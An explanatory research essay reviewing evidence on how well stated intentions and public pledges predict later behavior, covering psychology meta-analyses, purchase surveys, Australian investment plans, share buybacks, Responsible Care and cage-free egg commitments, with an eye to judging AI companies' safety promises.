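Intentions can correlate with behavior without causing it. People who already exercise tend to say that they intend to exercise, and they would probably continue if nobody asked. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) separates cause from habit by reviewing 47 experiments. Each experiment randomly assigned some people to a treatment that strengthened their intentions, such as a persuasive message, and compared their behavior with that of a control group.

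On average, the treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and changed behavior by 0.36. This put the average treated person above about 75% of the control group in intention, but only about 64% in behavior. Even the 0.36 may overstate the effect of intentions, because a treatment can affect behavior in other ways, such as by teaching people a skill.

The effect was smaller when people had little control over the outcome, when they were acting out of habit, and when more than about eleven weeks passed before the researchers measured the behavior. Ryan Rhodes and Lira Dickau found an even weaker link in a 2012 meta-analysis of experiments on physical activity, where an increase of 0.45 standard deviations in intentions led to an increase of only 0.15 standard deviations in behavior.

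These results matter more for changing behavior than for predicting it. An intention that only reflects habit can still help predict behavior, as long as the habit continues. But someone who pressures a company to announce better intentions should expect its behavior to change less than its announcements.

### Which intentions last

Sheeran and Webb (2016), in *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, review what makes people more likely to follow through on their intentions. The best indicator they found was stability, which researchers measure by asking people about their intentions twice and comparing the answers. It predicted follow-through better than how certain people said they were. In one study, stability affected how well people's answers matched their behavior six years later.

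Several other conditions seem to improve prediction mainly by making intentions more stable. People follow through more often when an intention rests on their own beliefs about the benefits than when it rests on social pressure, and when they expect to regret not acting. Having done something a few times also makes the intention to do it again more stable, but people who do it every day act out of habit, and their stated intentions then predict their behavior less well.

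People are also more likely to do easy things than hard ones, but their beliefs about how hard something will be do not consistently predict who will follow through. Sheeran and Webb suggest this may be because people generally underestimate the difficulty. A confident statement that a task is manageable is therefore weak evidence that it is.

People perform better when given a specific goal, such as getting an A, than when told to do their best. They often set targets that are too optimistic and miss them, but some experiments found that the optimistic goal made them try harder and achieve more than a realistic one would have. Measuring only whether people met the target would overlook that benefit.

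Telling others about an intention can make people less likely to act on it. This happens when they intend to do something partly because it fits an identity they want, such as being a good student, and others take notice of the intention. Sheeran and Webb's explanation is that the recognition already makes them feel they have the identity. The finding casts doubt on the common assumption that going public makes a promise more binding, but it concerns individuals who face no penalty for failing, and a company that breaks a public promise may face one.

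Tracking progress toward a goal makes people more likely to reach it, but many avoid it. Few regularly check their household energy use or bank balance. Sheeran and Webb call this avoidance "The Ostrich Problem" and attribute it to people's wish to keep a favorable view of themselves.

### What products and survey questions change

Psychologists mostly study health and students' habits. Morwitz, Steckel and Gupta studied purchases in *When Do Purchase Intentions Predict Sales* (1997). The journal version, published in 2007, reports two analyses of data from a wide range of products and survey methods. It identifies six conditions under which intentions correlate more strongly with purchases.

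| Intentions predict better for | Than for |
|---|---|
| Existing products | New products |
| Durable goods, such as cars | Nondurable goods, such as groceries |
| Short time horizons | Long time horizons |
| A specific brand or model | A whole product category |
| The share of people who try a product | Total sales in the market |
| Questions that compare several products | Questions about one product alone |

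Most of these have plausible explanations. People know more about products they have used before, and they think harder about a car than about a can of soup. Plans have more time to change over a longer period. Total sales also include repeat purchases, which depend on whether buyers like the product once they have it.

A question about a specific brand corresponds more closely to the purchase of that brand. The advantage of asking it is less obvious, though, because it could be easier to predict whether a person will buy any car than whether they will buy a particular make.

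The surveys being compared differed in many ways at once, so it is hard to isolate the effect of each condition. A higher correlation also doesn't necessarily mean that a forecaster gains more from asking about intentions. In the wireless telephone data that Armstrong and colleagues used, intentions improved on a no-change forecast more at six months than at two, though less at twelve. Intentions may well have been less accurate at six months than at two, but so was the no-change forecast.

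### Really new products

*Learning, Thinking, Buying, Using* (Alexander, 2008), a dissertation, examines why intentions predict behavior less well for new products. It led to a journal article with John Lynch and Qing Wang the same year. The dissertation distinguishes a new version of something familiar from a "really new" product, which lets people do things they could not do before but requires them to change their habits. Buyers of a really new product are unsure what they will get out of it.

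In 2004, Alexander asked 2,692 members of an online panel about 28 communication and entertainment products. Those who said they would get a product within six months rated how sure they were of its benefits and of the tradeoffs, how much they would have to change their behavior, and whether it would let them do new things. Alexander averaged the answers to give each product a newness score. Blogging services scored highest and flat-screen televisions lowest, although flat-screen televisions were as recent as streaming television, which had one of the highest scores.

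About four months later, 620 people reported whether they had followed through on a total of 1,738 intentions. The estimated chance that they had was 28% to 37% for flat-screen televisions and 13% to 19% for blogging. People had been about four times less likely to intend to get the newest products, so one might have expected those who did to be unusually keen.

The evidence on newness is weaker than it looks because newness varies between products, and the follow-up covered only 22 products, even though there were 1,738 intentions. When Alexander reanalyzed the data to allow for this, newness no longer had a statistically significant effect on follow-through unless the analysis also accounted for the products' prices and how many people already owned them.

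The finding about timing held up better. Among people who had not yet bought, the chance of buying in a given month fell over time for the newest products and rose for the most familiar ones. Alexander's explanation is that people focus on benefits when a purchase is far off and on costs and inconvenience when it is close. Take a familiar product with a benefit of 1 and a cost of 1, and a really new one with a benefit of 2 and a cost of 3. If distant buyers give benefits twice the weight of costs, both products are worth 1 to them:

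familiar: 2 × 1 − 1 = 1; really new: 2 × 2 − 3 = 1

When the purchase is close and the weights reverse, the values become

familiar: 1 − 2 × 1 = −1; really new: 2 − 2 × 3 = −4

The value of both products falls, but the value of the really new product falls much further. This explanation does not fit all the data, because it implies that follow-through should also decline over time for familiar products, but it increased. One possible reason is that "new video game titles" counted as a familiar product, and the survey's examples included *Halo 2*, which did not go on sale until November 2004, the last month of the follow-up.

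Alexander warns that companies that apply standard conversion rates from familiar products will overestimate sales of really new ones, and that the error will probably be worse the earlier they ask consumers about their intentions.

### Plans that say when, where and how

People fail to act on sincere intentions for ordinary reasons. In one study that Prestwich and colleagues cite, 70% of women who intended to examine their breasts for cancer but didn't do so said they forgot. In another, 45% of people who didn't exercise as intended said they were too busy. Others lack the means to act or haven't worked out what steps their goal requires.

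The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer proposed a remedy called an implementation intention, a plan that specifies when, where and how a person will act. For example, a person whose goal is "I intend to exercise" might form the plan "If it is tomorrow morning before work, then I will go jogging for 20 minutes." The plan links an opportunity to an action, so the person doesn't have to notice the opportunity and decide what to do at the same moment.

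One experiment asked people to collect a coupon from a nearby room. Half planned how they would collect it, and the other half planned how they would spend it. Of those who planned the collection, 80% picked up the coupon, compared with 50% of the others. Those who planned the collection were also faster to recognize words such as "corridor" that described the way to the room, and statistical analysis suggested that this faster recognition explained the difference in collection.

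Gollwitzer and Sheeran's 2006 meta-analysis covered many goals harder than picking up a coupon, which was easy and happened soon after the planning. Across 94 tests, planning had an average effect of 0.65 standard deviations, nearly twice the effect on behavior that Webb and Sheeran found for treatments that strengthened intentions.

Amy Dalton and Stephen Spiller found in 2012 that making such plans for several goals at once generally did not help, because it made people notice how hard it would be to achieve them all, which weakened their commitment. Planning did help when the researchers presented the goals as manageable.

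These experiments show that making a plan can cause people to act. People who were going to act anyway may also be more likely to make a plan. A plan is still useful evidence for a forecaster, because it is then a sign that someone is serious as well as something that makes them more so. Alexander found that people who intended to buy familiar products were more likely to have such plans than people who intended to buy really new ones, which may partly explain why they followed through more often.

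### When the question changes the answer

All these studies had to ask people about their intentions, and asking can change what people do. Morwitz, Eric Johnson and David Schmittlein showed this for purchases in *Does Measuring Intent Change Behavior?* (1993). In a consumer panel of more than 40,000 households, they compared those that had answered a question about their plans to buy a car or a personal computer with similar ones that had not.

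Over the next six months, 3.3% of the households that had answered a question about cars bought one, compared with 2.4% of the others. The figures for computers were 4.5% and 3.8%. Asking the question thus increased purchases by 37% for cars and 18% for computers. The change in behavior caused by asking people about their intentions is called the mere-measurement effect.

Households with little intention of buying, however, became less likely to buy the more often they were asked. Both effects were smaller for households that had owned the product before. A likely reason is that a question makes people think about a purchase and reminds them of how they already feel about it, which has less effect on people who have thought about it before.

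The study was a quasi-experiment that compared existing groups instead of randomly assigned ones, so differences between the households may have contributed to the result.

### Why surveyed customers are easier to predict

If a survey question encourages people who are inclined to buy and discourages those who aren't, it strengthens the link between intentions and purchases among respondents. Researchers call this self-generated validity, because the survey helps produce the relationship it is supposed to measure. It can happen even when the survey doesn't change total sales, as in this invented example, where half of the customers are inclined to buy.

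| | Not surveyed | Surveyed |
|---|---|---|
| Inclined to buy | 40% buy | 50% buy |
| Not inclined to buy | 20% buy | 10% buy |
| All customers | 30% buy | 30% buy |
| Correlation between inclination and purchase | 0.22 | 0.44 |

A company sees only the right-hand column, because it doesn't know the inclinations of people it never asked. If it applies the rates of 50% and 10% to all its customers, it gets the right total, 30%, as long as half of them are inclined to buy. If an advertising campaign raises that share to 80%, the company will forecast that 42% of all customers will buy, when only 36% of those it didn't survey will. It will expect twice the actual increase.

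Measuring the effect is difficult for the same reason. Pierre Chandon, Morwitz and Werner Reinartz found a way to do it in *Do Intentions Really Predict Behavior?* (2005). They first used the surveyed customers' answers to work out how intentions depend on things a company knows about every customer, such as past purchases. They then used this relationship to estimate what both surveyed and unsurveyed customers had intended before the survey, and compared how well these estimates predicted each group's later purchases.

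They did this in three large field studies covering online groceries, cars and personal computers. On average, the correlation between estimated intentions and purchases was 58% higher among surveyed customers than among similar unsurveyed customers. The estimates were imperfect, but the researchers produced them the same way for both groups, so estimation errors should not account for most of the difference.

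If the same inflation applied to the average correlation of 0.53, the correlation for people who were not asked about their intentions would be about 0.34. Intentions would then account for 11% of the variation in behavior, compared with 28%. This estimate is rough because it applies a ratio from three studies of purchases to a collection that included many other behaviors. Still, it suggests that 0.53 is closer to an upper limit than to a typical value for people who are not surveyed.

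Self-generated validity biases a forecast only when the forecaster applies survey results to people who weren't surveyed, because answering the questions made respondents' behavior more consistent with their answers. A company that makes a public commitment has in a sense always been surveyed, because it has stated its intention and knows that others heard it. Whether public scorecards change how AI companies behave is a separate question.

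### How large is the effect of asking?

Some early experiments found large effects. In 1987, Anthony Greenwald and colleagues reported that they had asked a small group of students to predict whether they would vote in the 1984 US presidential election. About 87% of those students voted, compared with about 62% of those who were not asked. But in 2003, Jennifer Smith, Alan Gerber and Anton Orlich reported that they had repeated the experiment with a larger and more varied group of voters and found no such effect on turnout.

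Later meta-analyses found a small average effect. *The impact of asking intention or self-prediction questions on subsequent behaviour* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) combined 116 tests and estimated it at 0.24 standard deviations. The same year, Angela Rodrigues and colleagues estimated it at 0.09 for health-related behavior alone. They also found signs of publication bias, where studies that find an effect are more likely to be published, so the true figure may be lower.

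If 30% of people would do something anyway, an effect of 0.24 would raise the share to about 40%, and an effect of 0.09 would raise it to about 34%. On the same scale, the 1993 results are about 0.18 for cars and 0.10 for computers. The 37% increase in car purchases sounds much larger than the later estimates mostly because few households buy a car in any six months.

The meta-analyses measured how much asking changes the average level of behavior. They therefore provide little evidence about self-generated validity, which can make answers look considerably more predictive without changing that average. The 58% figure rests on far less evidence than the mere-measurement effect does, so its exact size is uncertain.

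## How firms follow through on their own announced plans

Most of the evidence so far comes from people who answered for themselves or their households. In a company, the person who states a plan often isn't the one who decides whether to carry it out. *Predicting purchasing behavior on business-to-business markets* (Söderlund, Vilgon and Gunnarsson, 2001) concluded that business customers' intentions to buy again from a supplier may predict their purchases poorly, and that their past purchases may be a far better predictor.

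### What business customers say and what they buy

*Customer Satisfaction and Links to Customer Profitability* (Söderlund and Vilgon, 1999), an earlier working paper by two of the same researchers, gives figures for one such market. It covers 418 customers of a European paper wholesaler that sold to printers, industrial firms, military units and schools. In July 1995, interviewers phoned each customer's contact person and asked how likely the firm was to choose the wholesaler the next time it needed such goods. The researchers then matched the answers with the wholesaler's accounts.

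| Correlation with | Stated intention in 1995 | Same measure of purchases in 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of orders, 1996 | 0.11 | 0.96 |
| Number of orders, 1997 | 0.12 | 0.89 |
| Tons bought, 1996 | 0.06 | 0.97 |
| Tons bought, 1997 | 0.11 | 0.78 |
| Amount spent, 1996 | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| Amount spent, 1997 | 0.11 | 0.84 |

Stated intentions accounted for about 1% of the variation in customers' 1997 spending, while their 1995 spending accounted for about 71%. The average correlation between intentions and behavior for individuals, 0.53, is far higher than any of the figures for intentions here.

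The comparison puts intentions at a disadvantage, though, because the question asked which supplier the firm would choose, while the outcome was how much it bought. A small print shop that gets all its paper from the wholesaler would truthfully answer "definitely" and still buy much less than a large factory that splits its orders among several suppliers. Past purchases reflect the customer's size, which changes little in two years. Most contact people also gave similar, favorable answers, which left little variation for predicting purchases.

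A fairer test would be whether customers who meant to stay did so. The number of customers that bought anything fell by 8% in 1996 and by another 11% in 1997. Söderlund and Vilgon found that those who left had not been significantly less satisfied than those who stayed, but they did not compare the two groups' intentions.

The researchers suggested that the link was weak because of who answered the survey. The contact person usually placed the orders, but may have had little influence over the choice of supplier, may have seen things differently from colleagues, and may have changed jobs before the next order. Contracts can also keep a firm with a supplier whatever its staff think. Customers in the survey were more inclined to buy again than they were satisfied, and the researchers suspected that long-term contracts were part of the reason. They didn't test these explanations, but all of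 them would apply to a company spokesperson who describes what the engineers will do.

### How statisticians correct investment plans

Companies also make spending plans for their own use. Governments collect these plans because spending on buildings and equipment rises and falls sharply over the business cycle. Australia's method is unusually well documented. *Predicting Private New Capital Expenditure Using Expectations Data* (Australian Bureau of Statistics, 1994) describes a quarterly survey of about 8,500 businesses, including every business with more than 140 employees. The businesses report what they have spent and what they expect to spend in the financial year, which ends in June.

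There are seven estimates of each year's investment. The first comes five or six months before the year begins, and the seventh is the actual total. Dividing the actual total by an earlier estimate gives a realization ratio, so a ratio of 1.20 means businesses spent 20% more than they had expected. The bureau published these ratios for the years ending June 1982 to June 1993.

| Estimate | When businesses report it | Months of actual spending included | Lowest ratio | Average ratio | Highest ratio |
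|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5–6 months before the year | 0 | 1.03 | 1.36 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 2–3 months before | 0 | 1.02 | 1.25 | 1.48 |
| 3 | At the start | 0 | 0.93 | 1.10 | 1.24 |
| 4 | 3–4 months into the year | 3 | 0.95 | 1.04 | 1.14 |
| 5 | 6–7 months in | 6 | 0.97 | 1.01 | 1.06 |
| 6 | 9–10 months in | 9 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.01 |

The estimates become more accurate as the year approaches. The last three improve partly because they include money that businesses have already spent. But the first three contain only plans, and the gap between the highest and lowest ratios still narrows across them, from 0.64 to 0.31.

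Businesses spent more than they had planned, the opposite of the bias in studies of exercise and health screening, and the gap was wide when they reported their plans early. The bureau traced much of this gap to businesses that had reported no plans to invest. About 80% of the smallest businesses reported zero investment in a given period, compared with about 20% of the largest, and businesses expected to spend nothing more often than they actually spent nothing. A small firm may, for example, have to replace equipment that breaks unexpectedly.

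Larger businesses that did report a plan tended to spend less than planned. Over eight half-year periods from 1987 to 1991, the bureau compared planned and actual spending for businesses that reported some of each. Those with more than 275 employees spent 77% to 99% of what they had planned, and 86% on average. These figures overstate how fully businesses followed their plans, because they leave out those that planned to invest and then spent nothing. The bureau suggested that large firms may have reported their budget ceilings, which include a margin for inflation and other surprises.

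Once the bureau included the businesses that had reported zero, the same size group spent between 100% and 135% of the planned total. Unplanned spending by some firms thus more than made up for the shortfall at others. Similarly, households that had no plan to buy made many of the car purchases Juster studied. For judging whether a particular large company will do what it announced, the 86% is therefore more useful than the national ratio, which is above 1.

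Businesses also rounded their planned investment more often than their past investment. Among those with more than 140 employees, 42% rounded their expected investment and 3% rounded their actual investment. Among smaller businesses, the figures were nearly two-thirds and over one-third. The bureau took rounding as a sign that a business had not planned in detail.

### Choosing which past years to use

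Forecasters correct a new estimate by multiplying it by a past realization ratio, which is actual spending divided by the estimate. The choice of past years can determine whether they forecast growth or decline. In late 1993, businesses' fourth estimate of their spending for the year ending June 1994 was A$25,586 million. The previous year's ratio of 1.01 gave a corrected forecast of A$25,891 million, a rise of 0.3% on the previous year. The average ratio over the previous five years, 0.99, gave A$25,330 million, a fall of 1.8%.

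The earliest estimates need an extra step because businesses report them before the current year is over and its realization ratio is known. The bureau first forecast the current year from that year's fifth estimate, then used the forecast to calculate the missing ratio. A forecaster judging a company's promises has the same problem whenever the company makes a new one before the last one has fallen due.

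From 1982 to 1994, correcting the first estimate with the previous year's ratio gave a typical error of 15.6%, compared with 19.7% for the five-year average. Uncorrected, the first estimates would have been off by about 28% from 1982 to 1993, so either correction was much better than none. By the sixth estimate, the errors had fallen to 1.7% with the previous year's ratio and 1.3% with the five-year average. The bureau didn't compare either correction with a forecast that simply repeats last year's spending, so these figures don't show how much the plans themselves contributed.

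In mining, the five-year average ratio often predicted investment better than the previous year's ratio, because investment there varies so much that one year's ratio is a poor guide to the next. With the previous year's ratio, the error for first estimates was 24.4% for buildings and 14.9% for equipment. Much of the error for buildings came from one mistake in 1990, when businesses expected an office-building boom to continue.

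The correction made the forecast for 1990 less accurate. The corrected forecast was about A$39.2 billion, but businesses spent A$30.1 billion. They had spent 48% more than they first estimated in the year ending June 1989, near the end of a period of strong growth, but only 20% more the following year. The ratio of actual spending to first estimates tends to rise when the economy grows quickly and fall when it slows, so a correction based on past ratios is least reliable when conditions are changing.

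The bureau returned to this problem after the 2008 financial crisis, in *The Application of Realisation Ratios to the Survey of New Capital Expenditure* (2009). It pointed out that a five-year average describes the middle of the period, about two and a half years ago. The average at the time included the mining boom of 2004 to 2007, when businesses had spent far more than they planned, so projections based on it showed investment continuing to grow as the economy weakened. The bureau stopped publishing those projections and now publishes the full history of ratios, leaving users to decide which years resemble the present.

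CEIC's *Australia Private New Capital Expenditure*, which republishes the official series, gives a median ratio of actual to expected spending of 1.265 for first estimates from 1989 to 2020, with a low of 0.97 in 2013 and a high of 1.59 in 2006. In February 2025, businesses expected to invest A$148.0 billion in the year ending June 2026, as investingLive reported in *Australian Q3 headline capex -0.2% q/q (expected +0.8%)* (2025). Multiplying this by the median ratio would have given a forecast of A$187 billion. The final figure was A$210.0 billion, about 1.42 times the first estimate, according to Newsquawk's report on the seventh estimate. The corrected forecast was therefore 11% too low, while the uncorrected plans were 30% too low.

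The bureau reported in *New capital expenditure down 3.6 per cent in June* (2026) that businesses had raised their plans for the following year by 15.5% in the quarter between the second and third estimates, and attributed the increase to data centers and renewable energy. An increase of this size is not unusual, since businesses raised their plans by an average of 13% at the same stage from 1982 to 1993.

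### How well managers' plans predict spending

The Australian ratios show how far total investment differs from what companies planned, but not whether the companies that plan to invest more actually do. *Expectations and Investment* (Gennaioli, Ma and Shleifer, 2016) uses a quarterly survey in which chief financial officers of US companies said how much they expected their capital spending to change over the next twelve months. Across the economy, the correlation between planned and actual investment growth was 0.78.

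That figure is for totals over time, so it measures something different from the correlations for individuals. It shows that investment tends to grow faster in years when companies plan for it to, whereas Juster's purchase probabilities did not track changes in car purchases over time. It doesn't show that any particular company keeps to its plan.

The same survey shows that a sincere plan can rest on a bad forecast. Companies planned to invest more when their financial officers expected profits to grow, but those expectations were too optimistic after profitable years and too pessimistic after poor ones. The officers could presumably have made better forecasts by using their own companies' past profits.

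Japan's Ministry of Finance asks firms for their spending plans about six weeks into the financial year. *Capital Budgeting, Uncertainty, and Misallocation* (Charoenwong, Kimura and colleagues, 2021) compares these plans with actual investment in property and equipment at about 6,000 firms a year from 2005 to 2016. A statistical model based on each firm's expected productivity and a few features of its finances explained 8% of the variation in investment between firms in the same industry and year. Adding the firm's own plan raised this to 47%.

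This is much better than the 1% for the paper wholesaler's customers, probably for several reasons. The firms' plans and outcomes were measures of the same thing, whereas the wholesaler's customers were asked about one thing and measured on another. The plans also came from the firms' budgets, and some of the year had already passed. But Charoenwong and colleagues compared plans with expected productivity. They did not test how much a plan adds to a prediction based on the firm's investment the year before, so their result doesn't contradict the finding that past behavior predicts better than intentions.

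Firms invested more than planned when their sales or productivity beat expectations, and less when they fell short. Departing from the plan in either direction seemed to reduce profits. When the gap between planned and actual investment was larger by 1% of a firm's capital, its profit margin the next year was about 0.3 percentage points lower, or roughly US$2 million for an average firm in the sample. The researchers compared firms with similar productivity and investment, but they could not rule out that some other problem both disrupted the plan and reduced profits. If departing from the plan does reduce profits, firms have a financial reason to follow their budgets, which helps explain why budgets predict behavior well.

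### Share buybacks

A company can return cash to its shareholders by buying back its own shares. It can do this through a tender offer, in which it commits to buying a specified number of shares, or through an open-market program, in which it announces a target and then buys shares at the market price if and when it chooses. An open-market announcement therefore describes a specific plan that the company is free to drop.

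Stephens and Weisbach (1998), in *Actual share reacquisitions in open-market repurchase programs*, followed 450 programs that US companies announced from 1981 to 1990. On average, companies bought 74% to 82% of the announced number of shares within three years, which is high for plans that nobody could enforce.

Some companies bought several times as many shares as they had announced, and others only a small fraction, so the average of about 78% is not the chance that a given program was completed. If five companies buy 200%, 100%, 60%, 20% and 10% of their targets, the average is 78%, but only two have done what they announced. A forecaster who wants to know whether a company will meet its target needs the share of companies that met theirs, because the average amount bought can mislead.

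Stephens and Weisbach also found that companies bought more shares after their share price had performed poorly. A company can announce a program when its shares look cheap and stop buying when they recover. Stopping may be good management, but it means completion depends partly on later events that the announcement gave no information about.

Some companies announce a program and never carry it out. James Westphal and Edward Zajac found in *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (2001) that this was more common where the chief executive had more power over the board, and where the company's leaders already knew, from experience or from contacts at other companies, that a firm could adopt a policy without following it.

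Until 2004, investors had trouble telling whether a company was buying back the shares it had said it would. That January, the US Securities and Exchange Commission began requiring companies to disclose their repurchases every quarter, though it did not require them to buy any shares. Simkovic (2007), in *The Effect of Enhanced Disclosure on Open Market Stock Repurchases*, tracked the 365 programs announced that year and found that companies completed their programs more often and sooner than before. Other conditions also changed between the periods, so the rule may not explain the whole difference, but the result suggests that companies follow through more often when outsiders can check.

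Disclosure also lets investors judge a company by its record. In *Repurchases, Reputation, and Returns* (2012), Alice Bonaimé found that companies that had completed more of their earlier repurchase programs tended to complete more of the next one.

### Product announcements

Companies that announce new products have another motive to be optimistic, because the announcement can hold back competitors. If people believe that a better program is coming in six months, customers may put off buying a competitor's, and potential competitors may decide not to enter the market. Software that a company announces long before it is ready, or never releases, is called vaporware.

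Barry Bayus, Sanjay Jain and Ambar Rao examined such announcements in the software industry in *Truth or Consequences* (2001). They concluded that some companies had used vaporware deliberately to discourage competitors, while others were late because development took longer than they expected.

Outsiders can't tell from a missed date alone whether a company underestimated its development time or meant to mislead its rivals. The distinction may not matter much to someone who only wants to predict when the next product will arrive, since a company that habitually does either will be late again. It matters more to someone who wants to change the company's behavior, because better planning might help a company that underestimates its development time, but not one that already knows its dates are wrong.

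### How much weight to give a firm's own record

Investment plans predict best when the year is about to start or has already started, the money is in the budget, and changing course is expensive. Such plans are useful evidence by themselves after a correction for bias. A company can benefit from announcing an open-market buyback or a new product on the day of the announcement, then decide later whether to go through with it. To predict whether it will, a forecaster needs to know more about the company, and its record is an obvious place to look.

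But a company's record is usually short. Morrison's shrinkage formula, (α + x)/(α + β + n), can combine it with the records of other companies. Here x is the number of promises the company has kept out of n, and α and β describe how reliability varies between companies. Suppose companies keep half of their promises on average, and one company has kept four out of five.

| How much companies differ | α and β | Estimate after 4 kept out of 5 | Estimate after 8 kept out of 10 |
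|---|---|---|---|
| Very little | 20 and 20 | 53% | 56% |
| Moderately | 2 and 2 | 67% | 71% |
| A great deal | 0.5 and 0.5 | 75% | 77% |

If all companies are about equally reliable, a good record is mostly luck, and the forecast should stay close to the base rate of 50%. If some nearly always keep their promises and others hardly ever do, we can learn a lot about which type a company is from even five cases. Bonaimé's result is evidence that companies differ in this way, at least in their buybacks.

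The formula treats each company's reliability as fixed, which is risky. In the Australian data, older cases were misleading after conditions changed in 1990 and 2008. Using only the latest case helps if conditions change gradually, but not if outcomes are erratic, as in mining. A new chief executive or a sudden shortage of money could also make a company's record out of date.

A company's record also has to involve the same kind of act as the one being predicted. The paper wholesaler's customers were predictable because they needed paper every year. Similarly, if a company has published a safety report with each of its last five models, it is reasonable to expect one with the sixth. Those reports are much weaker evidence that the company would keep a promise to stop developing a dangerous model, since stopping would cost far more and the company may never have had to do it before.

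## How companies have kept public pledges in other industries, 1988 to 2025

Investment plans and share buybacks mostly serve the company that announces them. Promises to pollute less or to treat animals better are closer to AI safety commitments, because they cost the company money and mainly benefit others. Researchers and campaigners have tracked whether companies kept several sets of these promises.

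### The chemical industry's Responsible Care program

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans who viewed the chemical industry favorably fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% by 1990. Most people did not distinguish between one chemical company and another, so an accident at one hurt the reputation of all of them. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, a US trade group with about 180 members, responded with a code of conduct called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. Members ratified it in October 1989, though the industry usually dates the program to 1988.

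The code contained over 100 management practices but did not specify how much pollution a company had to cut. One rule called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", which a company could satisfy by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association did not require outside checks and had never expelled a member for falling short.

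Almost any member could comply with a code like this, so compliance is less informative than whether members cut pollution faster than other chemical companies. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), compared the two groups using a federal database in which factories report their toxic emissions. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of these companies were members in 1990, but members were large and owned about a third of the facilities.

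King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, using the legal thresholds for reporting a spill. The threshold is 1 pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for rubbing alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. They then calculated how much a facility of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit, and scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below that amount.

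Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. So were larger companies, those with well-known names and those that concentrated on chemicals, which all had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation. After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members relative to their branch of the industry. The difference was small, and it was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time. That second test relied only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Neither test showed any sign that membership sped up improvement.

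A comparison with the years before the program gives a similar result. Non-members' emissions fell faster after 1990 than before, by roughly 11 percentage points a year in the company-level analysis. The rate for members changed by only about 2 points.

This comparison could be unfair to the program. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier at the start. The program may also have drawn attention to companies outside it and pushed them to improve, in which case comparing members with non-members would make a success look like a failure. Emissions also fluctuate from year to year, and the statistical models explained less than a tenth of the variation in improvement.

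King and Lenox contrasted the program with one in the nuclear power industry, where the industry body had the backing of a government regulator that could inspect and shut down plants. They suggested that self-regulation may need penalties from well-informed outsiders. The chemical industry later moved partly in this direction. In *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (*Duke Chronicle*, 2002), an industry representative said the industry had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security program with third-party verification. King's later summary of the research, in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), lists outside pressure and impartial evaluation as features of programs that work.

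### Promises to obey the law

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examined what distinguishes companies that keep a promise to police themselves from those that don't. It studied whether US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act improved their compliance practices and results after committing to regulate themselves, using data from 1993 to 2003.

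Facilities were more likely to keep their promises when regulators were closely watching them and their competitors, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of penalties. A company that promises under threat may mainly want the threat to go away, whereas inspections continue after it has made the promise.

Facilities with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to follow through on their pledges. This matches the finding that past behavior predicts what people and companies do. It also means that pledges have limited effect, because the companies that most need to change are the least likely to keep them. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace enforcement.

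Regulators do not choose whom to inspect at random, so closely watched facilities may have differed from others in unmeasured ways. The promises also concerned existing law, so inspectors had legal standards to check and the power to punish violations, which they would not have for a purely voluntary promise.

### Cage-free eggs

Over the past decade, hundreds of food companies have promised to stop buying eggs from caged hens, many by 2025. These pledges are unusually useful to forecasters because there are so many of them and most have a clear deadline. But published success rates range from 48% to 92%.

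The highest fulfillment figure for cage-free egg pledges comes from the Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of the advocacy groups that campaign for them. Sarfas (2025), in *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%*, reports that companies had fulfilled 92% of the pledges due by 2024. That figure includes pledges fulfilled late, so the on-time rate is lower. For pledges due by 2023, the rate rose from 89% to 93% after the Alliance's report came out, according to a comment on *89% of cage-free egg commitments*, a forum post about that report.

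The rate also counts every pledge equally, as a reader pointed out in response to another forum post, *As of July 2025, 92% of cage-free egg commitments*. If nine small bakeries keep their pledges and a supermarket chain that buys as many eggs as all nine combined does not, companies have kept 90% of the pledges, but only half of the eggs they buy have become cage-free. Kroger, a large US grocery chain, missed its 2025 deadline, according to Humane World for Animals' *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare*.

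The fulfillment rate falls once it includes pledges due in 2025. *Tactics In Practice* (Polanco, 2026) found that by February 2, 2026, companies had fulfilled 64% of the pledges due before that year. Faunalytics, the research group that published the analysis, counts a pledge as fulfilled when the company announces that it is. More than 1,000 pledges came due in 2025. If the same number had come due in earlier years, and companies had fulfilled 92% of those, they would have fulfilled only 36% of the ones due in 2025. Companies that chose early deadlines probably had an easier task, and they have also had longer to fulfill any pledges they were late on.

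The lowest figure comes from EggTrack, a report by the charity Compassion in World Farming. According to Foodservice Footprint's *Egg challenge not quite cracked*, companies had fulfilled 48% of the 415 tracked pledges with a 2025 deadline. The same edition of EggTrack reports average progress of 85% toward cage-free supply. As with share buybacks, the average can be high even when many companies haven't fulfilled their pledges. In the UK, the average was 97%, but only 31 of 49 companies had finished.

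Many companies changed their pledges instead of openly missing them. Of the 852 pledges in EggTrack, companies had postponed 61, removed the deadline from 29 and withdrawn 50, or about one in six in total.

Some worldwide pledges became regional ones. *Asia Left Behind* (2026), a press release from animal advocates on LiveNews.co.nz, lists ten international companies that promised to use only cage-free eggs worldwide by 2025 and had not confirmed doing so in Asia. The hotel group IHG reported that 99.2% of its US hotels were aligned with its commitment, compared with none in Greater China. Unilever reported 100% cage-free eggs in Europe and North America but 7% in Asia and Oceania in 2023, and said it would end its global commitment. Kraft Heinz's 2026 policy covers only North America and Europe. *Company Perspectives On Cage-Free Egg Commitments In China* (Mukha, 2026) reports that most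 companies that promised cage-free eggs in China by 2025 had not kept that promise.

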